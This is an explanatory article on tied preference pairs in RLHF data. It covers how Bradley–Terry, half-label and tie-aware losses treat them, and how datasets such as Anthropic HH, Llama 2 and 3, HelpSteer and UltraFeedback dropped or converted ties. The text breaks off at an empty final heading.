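# Dropping tied pairs from the preference data that trains language models

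## Preference pairs, reward models and the tie that the loss cannot express

Preference data record which of two answers to the same prompt someone judged better. Developers of language models collect them because much of what makes an answer good, such as its tone or the right amount of detail, is hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to recognize when comparing two answers. Training a model on these judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

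Two responses to the same prompt form a *tied pair* when a labeller finds them equally good or has no preference between them, or when an automatic scoring rule gives them the same score. They form a *clear pair* when one is labelled better. The usual training loss accepts only clear pairs, so anyone who has collected ties must decide how to handle them before training. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes discarding ties as a common but wasteful practice.

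### One prompt and two answers

In one example from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in. The other says "sure" and asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The first is labeled *chosen* and the second *rejected*. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives this pair as an example that people could well call a tie. The chosen reply scored only 0.0027 points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 0.22, on ten scoring models that another team had trained on the dataset.

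This is a clear pair according to its label, but the two replies are *near-equal responses*, which means that their true quality differs little or not at all, whatever label they received. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) give an even plainer example in *RewardBench 2*, the answers "red" and "green" to a request to name a color of the rainbow.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using what became the standard method for training a chatbot on such pairs. For each prompt, one of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36. Two labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so for many pairs the label depends on who did the labelling.

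The team trained a *reward model* on these pairs. They removed the layer of a language model that predicts the next word and had the network output a single number instead, the score of a response to a prompt. The difference between the two scores in a pair is the *reward margin*. Training adjusts the network until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones.

In the last stage, the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. The penalty guards against over-optimization, where scores keep rising while the answers stop getting better. Nobody looks at the running question again in this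 stage, so if the reward model has come to score one of the two replies well above the other, the language model will move towards whatever sets that reply apart. Malik and colleagues note that developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several answers when a model is already in service.

Training recipes have grown since 2022. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the leading models of 2026 go through many rounds of training, and much of the effort now goes into reinforcement learning on checkable tasks such as mathematics. Preference pairs are still used. The open Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million of them, and the recipe for DeepSeek's R1 ends with a stage that combines checkable rewards with general preference reward models.

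### The Bradley–Terry loss

The step from pairs to scores rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write r₁ and r₂ for the scores of two responses and m = r₁ − r₂ for the margin. The Bradley–Terry model puts the chance that response 1 beats response 2 at

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(m)

where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) is the logistic function. A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73% and a margin of 2 gives 88%. Only differences count: adding ten points to every score changes nothing.

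To fit the scores, developers look for the reward model under which the labels in the dataset are most probable. That comes to minimizing, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at 1, 0.13 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. It keeps falling as the margin grows, without reaching a minimum. Every record therefore pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down, strongly when the margin is small or negative and weakly when it is large.

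Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the separate reward model's score with one computed from the language model itself. This score is β, the weight of the KL penalty, times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the current model and its probability under the starting model. What holds for ties in the Bradley–Terry loss therefore also holds for DPO.

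This scheme cannot represent a tie. The probabilities of the two outcomes add up to one, since σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, which leaves none for a third. A margin of zero means that each response is predicted to win half the time, not that the labeller is predicted to decline to choose. The data format has no place for a tie either, because each record has one slot for the chosen response and one for the rejected. If the two running replies fill those slots and have equal scores, training pushes their scores apart exactly as hard as it would for a correct answer and a wrong one with equal scores, because the record doesn't include how much better the winner was.

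### What one can do with a tied pair

The simplest way to handle a tied pair is to drop it, as Meta did with pairs of similar responses when it trained Llama 3. This discards the pair's label and leaves the reward model without any example of two responses that should score alike.

One can also pick a winner for a tied pair by flipping a coin. A *forced choice*, meaning a labelling form that offers no tie, may have much the same effect. Liu and colleagues assume that labellers who see no difference pick either response with equal probability. Another option is to let a tiny score difference decide, as Chen and colleagues deliberately did in a translation experiment. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence, scored them with the automatic quality metric BLEURT, took the two non-identical translations with the closest scores, and labelled the higher-scoring one the winner. Unlike a coin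 flip, a metric can be biased. If it scores long sentences slightly too high, the longer translation will tend to win these close calls.

The *half label* keeps the pair and gives up the winner, and it goes back to the early days of the method. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari games from human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. People could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The team discarded only the incomparable pairs. For every other pair it stored a target t, which was 1 if the first clip won, 0 if the second won and 0.5 if they were equal, and it minimized

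loss = −t log σ(m) − (1 − t) log σ(−m)

When t is 1 or 0, one term vanishes, leaving the loss for clear pairs. This shortened loss needs a winner because it has chosen and rejected slots, but the Bradley–Terry probability also works with a label of one half. In some Atari games, both clips in a pair often earned zero reward, and the simulated labeller that Christiano and colleagues used for comparison then reported indifference. They remark that such ties still give the reward predictor a good deal of information, provided they are not too common.

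Software that accepts only chosen and rejected responses can get to the same place if one enters the tied pair twice, once in each order. The two records together contribute

−log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = 2 × [−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m)]

and the bracket on the right is the half-label loss. The slope of the sum is 2σ(m) − 1. That is negative for margins below zero and positive for margins above it, so the loss is lowest at a margin of exactly zero, where the sum equals 2 log 2, or about 1.39. The only difference between the two treatments is weight: in both orders a tied pair counts double against a clear pair, unless one halves its weight.

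Labeling a tied pair by a fair coin flip is similar to giving it a label of one half. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) contains a short proof that the loss is linear in the target, so the average loss over random labels equals the loss at the average label. If the coin is flipped again on every pass through the data, the reward model gets half-label training on average. But a dataset stores the result of only one flip. Over many similar pairs the flips still balance out, but on any single pair the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart in the direction the coin picked.

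Half labels cannot distinguish a pair over which every labeller is indifferent from a pair that splits labellers into two firm camps, because a target of 0.5 means only that each response wins half the time. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, write that counting a tie in sport as half a win and half a loss breaks the model's assumptions, but can work well if the aim is to estimate how strong the teams are rather than how probable each result is.

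### Models with a third outcome

The remaining option is to replace the Bradley–Terry model with one that gives ties a probability. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces statistical work on such models from Glenn and David, who added a threshold to an older comparison model in 1960, to Rao and Kupper in 1967 and Davidson in 1970.

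Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge whose senses are not sharp enough to pick up a small difference has no real preference to express. *A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) draws the practical advice that such a judge should declare a tie. In the model, the judge perceives the margin plus some random noise, which follows a logistic distribution. If the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α in either direction, the response it favours wins, and anything in between is a tie. With θ = exp(α) this gives

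P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + θ exp(r₂)) = σ(m − α)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × σ(m − α) × σ(−m − α)

When θ = 1, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Two equal responses tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is one half when θ = 3.

Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom, a rule from the theory of choice. Applied to pairs, it requires the probability that response 1 wins, over the probability that response 2 wins, to equal exp(r₁)/exp(r₂). The Rao–Kupper model breaks this rule. Davidson kept it and added the condition that the tie probability be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, that is, to the square root of their product:

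P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + 2ν √(exp(r₁) exp(r₂)))

P(tie) = 2ν √(P(1 beats 2) × P(2 beats 1))

When ν = 0, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Equally good responses tie with probability ν/(1 + ν), which is one half when ν = 1. Some authors leave out the factor of 2. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) gives the same probability as δ/(2 + δ), which is one half when δ = 2, so parameter values from different papers may need converting before comparison.

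With both parameters at the value that makes equal responses tie half the time, the formulas give these probabilities for the higher-scoring response, in rounded percentages:

| Reward margin | Bradley–Terry: win / loss | Rao–Kupper, θ = 3: win / tie / loss | Davidson, ν = 1: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 50 | 25 / 50 / 25 | 25 / 50 / 25 |
| 1 | 73 / 27 | 48 / 42 / 11 | 39 / 47 / 14 |
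| 2 | 88 / 12 | 71 / 25 / 4 | 53 / 39 / 7 |
| 4 | 98 / 2 | 95 / 5 / 1 | 78 / 21 / 1 |

As the margin grows, the probability of a tie falls much more slowly in Davidson's model than in the other model, so a margin of 2 does not mean the same thing in both. For a tied pair, the training loss in both models is −log P(tie), which is lowest at a margin of zero, as it is with a half label. Unlike a half label, both models also predict how likely a tie is.

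Researchers often set the tie parameter by convention. Chen and colleagues assume that equal responses tie half the time and set θ = 3 and ν = 1. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video with a Bradley–Terry loss extended to ties, sets its parameter at 5; in the Rao–Kupper formula, equal items would then tie two times in three. The parameter could instead be estimated from data. As Firth and colleagues explain, the maximum-likelihood fit of Davidson's model picks the parameter at which the expected number of ties equals the observed number. The same fit depends on each item's results only through its wins plus half its ties, which partly explains why counting a tie as half a win works as well as it does for estimating strength.

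In both models, a tie indicates that two items are close. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* cautions that the classical work treated ties as a minority outcome among nearly equal players. A labeller who gives no preference because neither answer made sense to them is not reporting that the answers are close. The 2017 experiments recorded such cases separately with a "cannot compare" option.

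The two models also give different predictions for the comparisons that remain after ties are dropped. In Davidson's model, these comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with the same scores. Rao and Kupper's model departs from that formula. At a margin of 1 and θ = 3, for example, the better response wins 81% of the remaining comparisons, compared with 73% under Bradley–Terry. Whether a dataset without ties still leads to the right margins therefore depends partly on how labellers decide that a pair is tied.

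## Human-labelled data: forced choices and discarded grades

The number of tied pairs in a dataset depends first on which answers the labelling form allows. Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA all collected their best-known preference data with forced choices. A labeller who sees no difference usually marks the weakest preference the form allows. Anthropic dropped these weak preferences, while Meta trained on them for Llama 2 and dropped them for Llama 3. NVIDIA gave each pair to several people, averaged their answers and dropped the pairs that averaged zero.

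### Anthropic's HH data

The HH-RLHF dataset, which contains the two replies about a running routine, comes from open-ended chats between crowdworkers and Anthropic's language models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At each of the model's turns, a worker saw two possible responses, chose one and continued the conversation from it. Workers collecting data on helpfulness chose the more helpful and honest response, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one.

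Workers could also show how strongly they preferred a response by pressing one of a row of buttons between A and B, with small letters towards the middle for weak preferences. No button meant "no preference". The detailed instructions for the helpfulness task told workers to press the small A or the small B if they found two responses equally helpful or unhelpful, especially when both had serious problems. Bai and colleagues then kept only the comparisons with a preference stronger than the weakest one available, and they remark that their data therefore include no ties. This filter removed the ties that workers had recorded as minimal preferences.

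Anthropic told its workers that pressing a middle button would help it avoid teaching the AI bad behaviour. Discarding the pairs they marked this way makes sense when both responses are bad, because a response with an invented fact would otherwise earn a higher score for beating a worse one. The argument doesn't apply to two good responses, but the same rule removed those pairs as well.

About 162,000 comparisons remained. Some 86,000 came from an early model, 54,000 from a model whose answers a reward model had pre-selected, and 22,000 from models already trained on human feedback. Bai and colleagues do not report alongside these figures how many comparisons they removed, so one cannot calculate a *tie rate* for HH, the share of all labelled pairs that are tied.

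The rule removed pairs that workers marked with the weakest preference, but many pairs of nearly equal responses remained. The running example is one of them, and the worker must have marked a stronger preference for it to survive. Its average margin across ten reward models corresponds to a predicted win rate of 50.07%, and the ten margins varied too widely to have all favoured the same reply. Many other pairs in the dataset also had an average margin near zero.

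That result calls for some caution, because the ten models learned from the same labels they were scoring. A margin near zero can mean that the two replies are about equally good, that workers contradicted one another on similar pairs, or that the difference was real but too subtle for the models to learn.

Labels from Anthropic's own researchers give a more direct check. They labelled about 320 comparisons from the test set and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips, even though all these pairs had passed the filter. If every pair were either obvious to everyone or a pure toss-up, 63% agreement would mean that only about a quarter were obvious. Real pairs don't divide so neatly, and Bai and colleagues suspect this was a poor sample because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

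### Four grades at Meta

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that Meta also made its annotators choose. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different variants of the model and picked one, then marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons this way in 14 weekly batches, covering both helpfulness and safety.

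The lowest grade does the job of Anthropic's small letters, but Meta did not throw it out. It trained its helpfulness reward model on all of its helpfulness comparisons and used the grades to change the loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Here m is a margin that depends on the grade. The team tried a small version, with m equal to 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 from the strongest grade to the weakest, and a large version with 3, 2, 1 and 0. Pairs where the annotator saw a bigger difference therefore need a bigger gap in scores to reach the same loss. For a "significantly better" pair under the large version, the loss is 3.05 instead of 0.69 when the two scores are equal, and it falls to 0.69 only when the chosen response scores three points higher.

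For the weakest grade, m is zero, which leaves the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Training on a pair the annotator was unsure about therefore still pushes the two scores apart. At equal scores, the slope of the loss is 0.5 for such a pair and 0.95 for a "significantly better" one, so an unsure choice has just over half the effect of a firm one.

The unsure picks contained little that a model could learn. On test data, the final helpfulness model matched the annotator's choice in 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of the "better" pairs, 60.9% of the "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of the "negligibly better / unsure" pairs. Across the same four categories, the safety model's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 55.3% on its own test set. A model cannot beat 50% on random labels, so figures near 55% suggest that most of the unsure labels were close to random, with a faint real preference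 in some.

In a comparison of helpfulness models, the margin term raised overall accuracy slightly, from 62.5% without it to 63.0% with the small version and 62.9% with the large one. The gains came mostly on pairs with a clear difference. On pairs with the weakest grade, accuracy fell from 55.0% with the small version to 54.3% with the large one.

Touvron and colleagues chart how common the weakest grade was and write that the share of similar pairs rose dramatically from batch to batch. They explain that as the model improved, both responses got better and annotators found it harder to tell them apart.

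The accuracy figures give a rough lower bound on the share of weak grades. The model without a margin term got at least 66.9% right in each of the two strongest grades and at least 54.5% in each of the two weakest. Its overall accuracy was 62.5%, so at least a third of the helpfulness test pairs must have had one of the two weakest grades. The same calculation for the safety test set gives more than half. The share was probably higher in the training data, because the team set aside 1,000 test comparisons from each batch regardless of its size, and the late batches, in which weak grades were most common, were by far the largest. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356.

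For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta kept the forced choice and the four grades but renamed the lowest one "marginally better". This time it used only pairs with one of the top two grades for both the reward model and DPO, and discarded the rest as too similar. It also dropped the margin term because its benefit had shrunk as the data grew. Meta published the share of comparisons in each subject, including 82% in general English, but not the total number or how many it discarded. If the grades were distributed as in the helpfulness tests for Llama 2, the rule would have removed at least a third of the data. This is only an extrapolation, since both the models and the wording of the lowest grade had changed.

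On some prompts, Llama 3's annotators also edited the chosen response to improve it, which gave a ranking of three: edited, chosen, rejected. This partly makes up for the loss, because an edit creates a clear pair even where the two original responses were hard to tell apart. Anthropic had offered some of its workers a similar option late in the HH project and stored the edited and original responses as a pair, which affected less than 10% of that last part of the data.

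### Several labellers per pair at NVIDIA

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) describe a form with seven options in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators can rate either response slightly better, better or much better, which gives a score of 1, 2 or 3, made negative if they prefer the first response. The seventh option, "Neither response is valid", is for pairs too bad to be worth comparing. The team deliberately left out an option for equally good responses, citing Anthropic and Meta as precedents. It wanted annotators to look harder for small differences instead of avoiding a choice.

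Three to five annotators labelled each pair. The team then processed their answers in this order:

1. Keep the three answers that lie closest together.
2. Discard the pair if those three answers span more than two points. This removed 10% of the pairs.
3. Average the three answers and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Discard the pair if the result is 0. This removed 22% of the pairs that were left.

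The last step cut the dataset from 9,125 pairs to 7,118. Together, the two filters removed about 30% of the pairs. Wang and colleagues say they removed the zeros because an average near zero reflects low confidence and could add noise to training.

Since no annotator could answer 0, every zero comes from people who picked opposite sides. Three answers that span at most two points can include both signs only if each is −1 or 1. Each discarded zero therefore stands for two votes of "slightly better" one way and one the other way, or one vote each way in the few cases with only two usable answers. People who see hardly any difference and have to choose would probably answer this way.

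But the rule catches fewer of these pairs when there are more annotators, although more annotators should make a tie easier to recognize. If all annotators are indifferent and choose between the two "slightly better" options by coin flip, three annotators split two to one 75% of the time, and the pair is dropped. With four, the pair gets a zero only if the votes split evenly, which happens 38% of the time. With five, at least three always agree, the first step keeps those three votes, and the pair always enters the training data as a clear preference.

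Dropping split votes can also remove pairs for which a real majority exists. If 70% of people slightly prefer one response, three randomly chosen annotators will split 63% of the time. Using the share of votes as the training target would keep some of the information lost when these pairs are dropped. With two votes out of three, the target would be 2/3, and the loss would be lowest at a margin of 0.69. Three votes give only a noisy estimate of the true share, so individual targets would often be off, but the errors would average out over many pairs.

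The filters raised agreement between annotators, which Wang and colleagues measured with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.489 for the raw answers. Keeping the three closest answers and dropping wide spreads raised it to 0.843, and dropping the zeros raised it to 0.878. This is weaker support for the filters than it looks, because removing answers on which people disagree automatically raises agreement, whether or not the remaining labels are closer to what most users would prefer.

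The team also tried a softer treatment for the weak preferences that remained. It multiplied the loss of each pair by the strength of the preference,

loss = −s log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

with s equal to 1, 2 or 3, so that a "slightly better" pair counts a third as much as a "much better" one. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, this version scored 92.7. The plain loss and a loss with Meta's kind of margin both scored 91.5. In this formula a pair with a strength of 0 would have no weight at all, so even a tied pair that slipped through the filter would not affect the model.

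### The tie-breaking rule in HelpSteer3

NVIDIA's next collection is more than four times as large. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* 40,476 pairs on general questions, science, programming and conversations in 13 languages other than English, labelled by over 6,400 annotators. The seven options and the averaging stayed the same, but the team now removed a pair if even one annotator had called both responses invalid, whereas for HelpSteer2 it had set aside only that annotator's answer. It also kept pairs with an average of 0 out of reward model training but left them in the public release, so others can train on them. The paper shows their share only in a chart.

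Under the published guidelines, annotators who consider two responses tied should slightly prefer the shorter one, or use their own judgement if the lengths are the same. The guidelines also call for "slightly better" when the difference is a matter of personal preference, and allow small grammatical errors to decide between responses that otherwise look equal.

If three annotators all see a tie and follow the length rule, all three mark the shorter response as slightly better. The average is then 1 or −1, and the pair enters training as a clear preference for the shorter response. If the annotators disagree about which response is slightly better, the average is 0 and the pair is left out. How often unanimous ties become clear preferences depends on how closely annotators followed the rule, which the paper does not measure. But the labels on some of these pairs come from an instruction to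 favour the shorter response, so they don't average out as coin flips would.

The averages also differ between parts of the dataset. For general questions, science and code, they cluster around "better" in both directions. For the multilingual part, they cluster around zero, as they do in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual annotators, supplied by Translated, may hedge more, while Scale AI, which supplied the others, may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection called ShareGPT, may have been easier, so different models did about equally well on them.

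Neither explanation is enough alone. Scale AI also labelled HelpSteer2-Preference, where the answers cluster around zero. The code prompts also came from ShareGPT, but their answers are further from zero. Perhaps both factors matter, or Scale AI changed how it trained annotators between the two projects. Either way, the same form with the same seven options produced very different shares of near-zero averages.

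### When a zero reaches the training code

HelpSteer3 includes the zeros, so software that loads it has to handle them. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, part of its open training library NeMo RL, prepares the dataset for DPO. It puts the first response in the chosen slot if the average is below zero and the second if it is above zero. If the average is exactly zero, it copies the first response into both the chosen and rejected slots and logs a warning that the better response is unknown.

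This looks like a way to keep tied pairs, but it amounts to dropping them. The margin between a response and itself is zero whatever the model does:

loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₁) = −log σ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.69

The loss is constant, so it has no slope and does not change the model. The second response never enters the calculation, whereas a half label would make the loss compare the two different responses and pull their scores together. The copied record only takes up a place in the batch. If a fifth of a batch consists of such records, the average update is a fifth smaller than if clear pairs with the same average slope filled the batch.

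A developer who trains on HelpSteer3 with this code will see all the pairs processed without an error, and the reported average loss will be a little higher than the average for the untied pairs. The warning in the log is the only sign that the tied pairs have no effect on training.

### Forms with a button for ties

Some projects let people report a tie. Christiano and colleagues used half labels for ties in 2017, and OpenAI did the same in 2021 when it trained the reward model for WebGPT, a system that answered questions with the help of web searches. So the practice of dropping ties did not arise from the lack of a method for using them.

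The largest public source of tied pairs today is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for either one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Ties made up 29.4% of the votes in one public release of these conversations. The release includes the ties, but anyone who trains a standard reward model on it has to find some use for them or leave them out.

### Why the tie rates cannot be compared

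The 29.4% from Chatbot Arena counts people who said they saw no winner, while the 22% from HelpSteer2-Preference counts pairs on which people named different winners. No answer in HelpSteer2-Preference is equivalent to a tie vote in Chatbot Arena, so the two figures don't show that the datasets contain about the same amount of indifference.

A half label cannot distinguish *indifference*, where a person finds two responses equally good, from *disagreement*, where people prefer different responses. Suppose a user asks for advice on a difficult conversation with a parent, and one reply is blunt while the other is gentle. If everyone thinks both would serve equally well, it does not matter which one a model learns to give. If half the users want the blunt reply and dislike the gentle one, and the other half feel the reverse, the choice matters a great deal, and no single reply will please everybody.

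NVIDIA's procedure only partly separates disagreement from indifference. Weak disagreement ends up among the zeros, where it is hard to distinguish from indifference. Pairs with strong disagreement may be removed or kept. If three annotators answer −3, −3 and 3, their answers span six points, and the second step removes the pair. But if two more annotators answer −3 and 3, the first step keeps the three identical answers, and the pair enters the data as "much better", the strongest label available, although two of the five annotators hold the opposite view just as firmly.

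HelpSteer2 also allows an unusually direct test of how much the form of judgement matters, because the same annotators judged the same responses in two ways. They first rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale and then stated a preference. The helpfulness scores were tied in 26.8% of the pairs, and the average preference was zero in 21.9%. Of the pairs with tied scores, 45.5% still had a consistent preference for one response. Conversely, 7.4% of all pairs had an average preference of zero although their helpfulness scores differed by at least one point, which Wang and colleagues attribute to disagreement between annotators. This group makes up about a third of the pairs with an average preference of zero.

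The lowest grade is also worded differently across datasets, so dropping it removes different groups of pairs. Meta's lowest grade for Llama 2 covered both negligible differences and being unsure. An annotator may be unsure even when the difference is large, for example if they suspect that one of two proofs contains a serious error but don't know which. Llama 3's lowest grade, "marginally better", doesn't obviously cover that case. HelpSteer3's lowest grade includes all ties, matters of taste and minor differences in formatting.

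The number of grades also matters, because a finer scale lets people express a small preference more easily without choosing the bottom grade. Anthropic removed only its weakest grade, while Meta removed two of four for Llama 3. On the Llama 2 test data, models agreed with annotators on about 61% of the "slightly better" pairs, noticeably more than on the unsure ones. Removing both grades therefore discards many real preferences along with the ties.

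Pairs of bad responses also make tie rates hard to compare. Chatbot Arena has a separate vote for them, so its tie rate depends on whether "both are bad" counts as a tie. Anthropic used the same middle buttons for them as for pairs of good responses. NVIDIA gave them their own option and removed them before calculating any averages, so its 22% figure excludes them.

The tie rate depends on the models that wrote the responses as much as on the people who judged them. During the Llama 2 project, the share of pairs graded unsure grew while the form stayed the same, because both responses were getting better. HelpSteer3 drew its responses from 17 models of very different sizes and always paired two different models, which should make clear differences more common. A developer who compares two samples from one strong model will see more near-equal responses and lose more data to the same filter.

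Telling indifference from disagreement would require a dataset with both a tie option and several labellers for each pair. Chatbot Arena offers a tie option but usually collects only one vote on each pair of answers, while NVIDIA uses several labellers but gives them no tie option. The table lists what each collection allowed and what happened to the ties.

| Dataset | Answers open to the labeller | What the developer did | Share lost |
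|---|---|---|---|
| Video clips, Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Either clip, equal, cannot compare | Kept ties as half labels, dropped "cannot compare" | No ties |
| Anthropic HH (2022) | A or B, with strength of preference; no tie | Dropped the weakest preferences | Not given |
| Llama 2 (2023) | A or B, four grades down to "negligibly better / unsure" | Trained on all grades, with a margin of 0 for the lowest | None |
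| Llama 3 (2024) | A or B, four grades down to "marginally better" | Trained on the top two grades only | Not published |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2025) | A or B, three grades each; neither valid | Dropped wide spreads, then averages of 0 | 10%, then 22% of the rest |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | A or B, three grades each; neither valid | Dropped wide spreads and pairs with any "neither valid" answer; released averages of 0 but did not train on them | Averages of 0 shown only in a chart |
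| Chatbot Arena, one release | A, B, tie, both are bad | Released the ties | None in the release; 29.4% if one trains on clear pairs only |

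## Rated data: how scores become pairs and ties disappear

For much preference data, a language model rates each response separately, and a script then converts the ratings into pairs. This conversion is called *binarization*. Two responses may both get a 4, but the finished pairs cannot record a tie, so depending on how the script is written, it either drops the pair or labels one response as the winner.

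### UltraFeedback and its two scores

UltraFeedback, released in 2023, is the best-known dataset of this kind. Its 63,967 prompts come from six older collections. For each prompt, the builders picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected one response from each. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports a total of 255,864 responses. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also critiqued each response and gave it an overall score of up to 10.

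The four responses to each prompt form six pairs, so the dataset contains about 383,000 pairs. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) found identical quality scores in 17.0% of them, or about 65,000 tied pairs, an average of one per prompt.

Hugging Face's H4 team converted UltraFeedback's scored responses into pairs to train its chatbot Zephyr. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), the response with the highest overall score becomes the chosen one, and a random pick from the other three becomes the rejected one. The two can therefore have equal scores. Guo and colleagues found equal scores in 12.1% of the resulting pairs, or about 7,700 pairs if every prompt produced one pair.

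In one of these pairs, the prompt asks what Ninette de Valois did professionally. Both replies describe her as a ballet dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet in London, but the reply labelled as chosen also ends with "Confidence: 95%". Training on this pair pushes a model slightly towards adding confidence figures, even though GPT-4 scored both replies 8.5.

The H4 team's pairing rule can explain the fall from 17.0% to 12.1% even if the team removed no ties. The rule pairs a top-scoring response with a random one of the other three, so two responses that share second place are never paired. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, drew 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts and found a tie for GPT-4's top score in 28% of them. When two responses share the top score, the random draw picks the other top scorer a third of the time. At least 9% of the pairs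 should therefore be tied, and somewhat more once three-way and four-way ties are counted, so 12.1% is about what one would expect with no filter.

### Argilla's version

The data company Argilla made its own version after it noticed a fault in the overall scores. In about 2,000 examples, GPT-4's critique was highly negative but the overall score was very high, usually 10, according to the model card for *notus-7b-v1*, a chatbot Argilla trained on the new data. Argilla ignored the overall score and used the response with the highest average across the four aspect ratings as the chosen one. Argilla reports that this response differed from the chosen one in Zephyr's data in about half of the cases.

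The faulty scores can explain only about 3 of those 50 percentage points. Arbitrary picks among tied top scores might explain another 15. For the remaining prompts, two scores from the same judge ranked different responses first. Many of the top responses were probably so close that the winner depended on which score was used.

The binarization function in distilabel, Argilla's open-source library for building preference datasets, pairs the highest-rated response with another one. The "random" strategy picks the other response at random, and "worst" picks the lowest-rated one. By default, both strategies drop the example if the two average ratings are equal. A setting called `keep_ties` turns this filter off, but the tied pair then enters the data with one response marked chosen and the other rejected, so the data doesn't record the tie.

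Argilla probably did not use exactly these defaults to make the dataset it released. Hugging Face's *Preference Datasets for DPO* lists 63,600 rows for the first version, only about 400 fewer than the number of prompts in UltraFeedback. Unless equal averages were very rare, drawing the rejected response at random and then filtering out ties would have removed thousands of rows, so either the first version contains tied pairs with arbitrary winners or Argilla must have drawn the rejected responses only from those with a lower average.

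A later Argilla version pairs the chosen response with every rejected one instead of one picked at random. Someone converted this version for a competition on predicting Chatbot Arena votes and wrote that a second upload added ties "that were previously filtered out". The note now appears on Baselight's page *LLM Human Preference Data*. It is unclear from the note whether Argilla or the person who converted the data filtered out the ties.

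Ties can also be avoided when pairs are sampled. For experiments on parts of UltraFeedback, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) took the highest-scoring response as chosen and a random lower-scoring one as rejected. This rule never pairs equal scores, and it drops a prompt only if all its responses scored the same.

### One prompt worked through

Suppose four responses to a prompt have average ratings of 4.5 (A), 4.5 (B), 4.0 (C) and 2.0 (D). The script picks A as the best because it comes before B. The table shows what happens to each of the six pairs.

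| Pair | Score gap | Best against random other | Best against worst | All pairs, equal scores dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0 | One time in three | Never | Dropped |
| A–C | 0.5 | One time in three | Never | Kept |
| A–D | 2.5 | One time in three | Always | Kept |
| B–C | 0.5 | Never | Never | Kept |
| B–D | 2.5 | Never | Never | Kept |
| C–D | 2.0 | Never | Never | Kept |

If the random draw lands on B, the H4 rule records a win for A, while Distilabel's default discards the whole prompt, so A–C and A–D can't be used either. The rule in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* excludes B from the draw and selects A–C and A–D half the time each.

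Pairing the best response with the worst always selects A–D. Adding a filter for equal scores would change little, because it would remove a prompt only if all four responses had the same rating. A developer using this method could truthfully report dropping almost no ties, even though the method leaves out five of the six pairs, including all the close ones.

The missing pairs can be recovered for UltraFeedback, at least, because the original release has all four responses and their ratings. They can't be recovered from a binarized file that has only the chosen and rejected columns. Guo and colleagues used the original release to build training sets of 20,000 pairs in which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties.

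### How the scale makes ties

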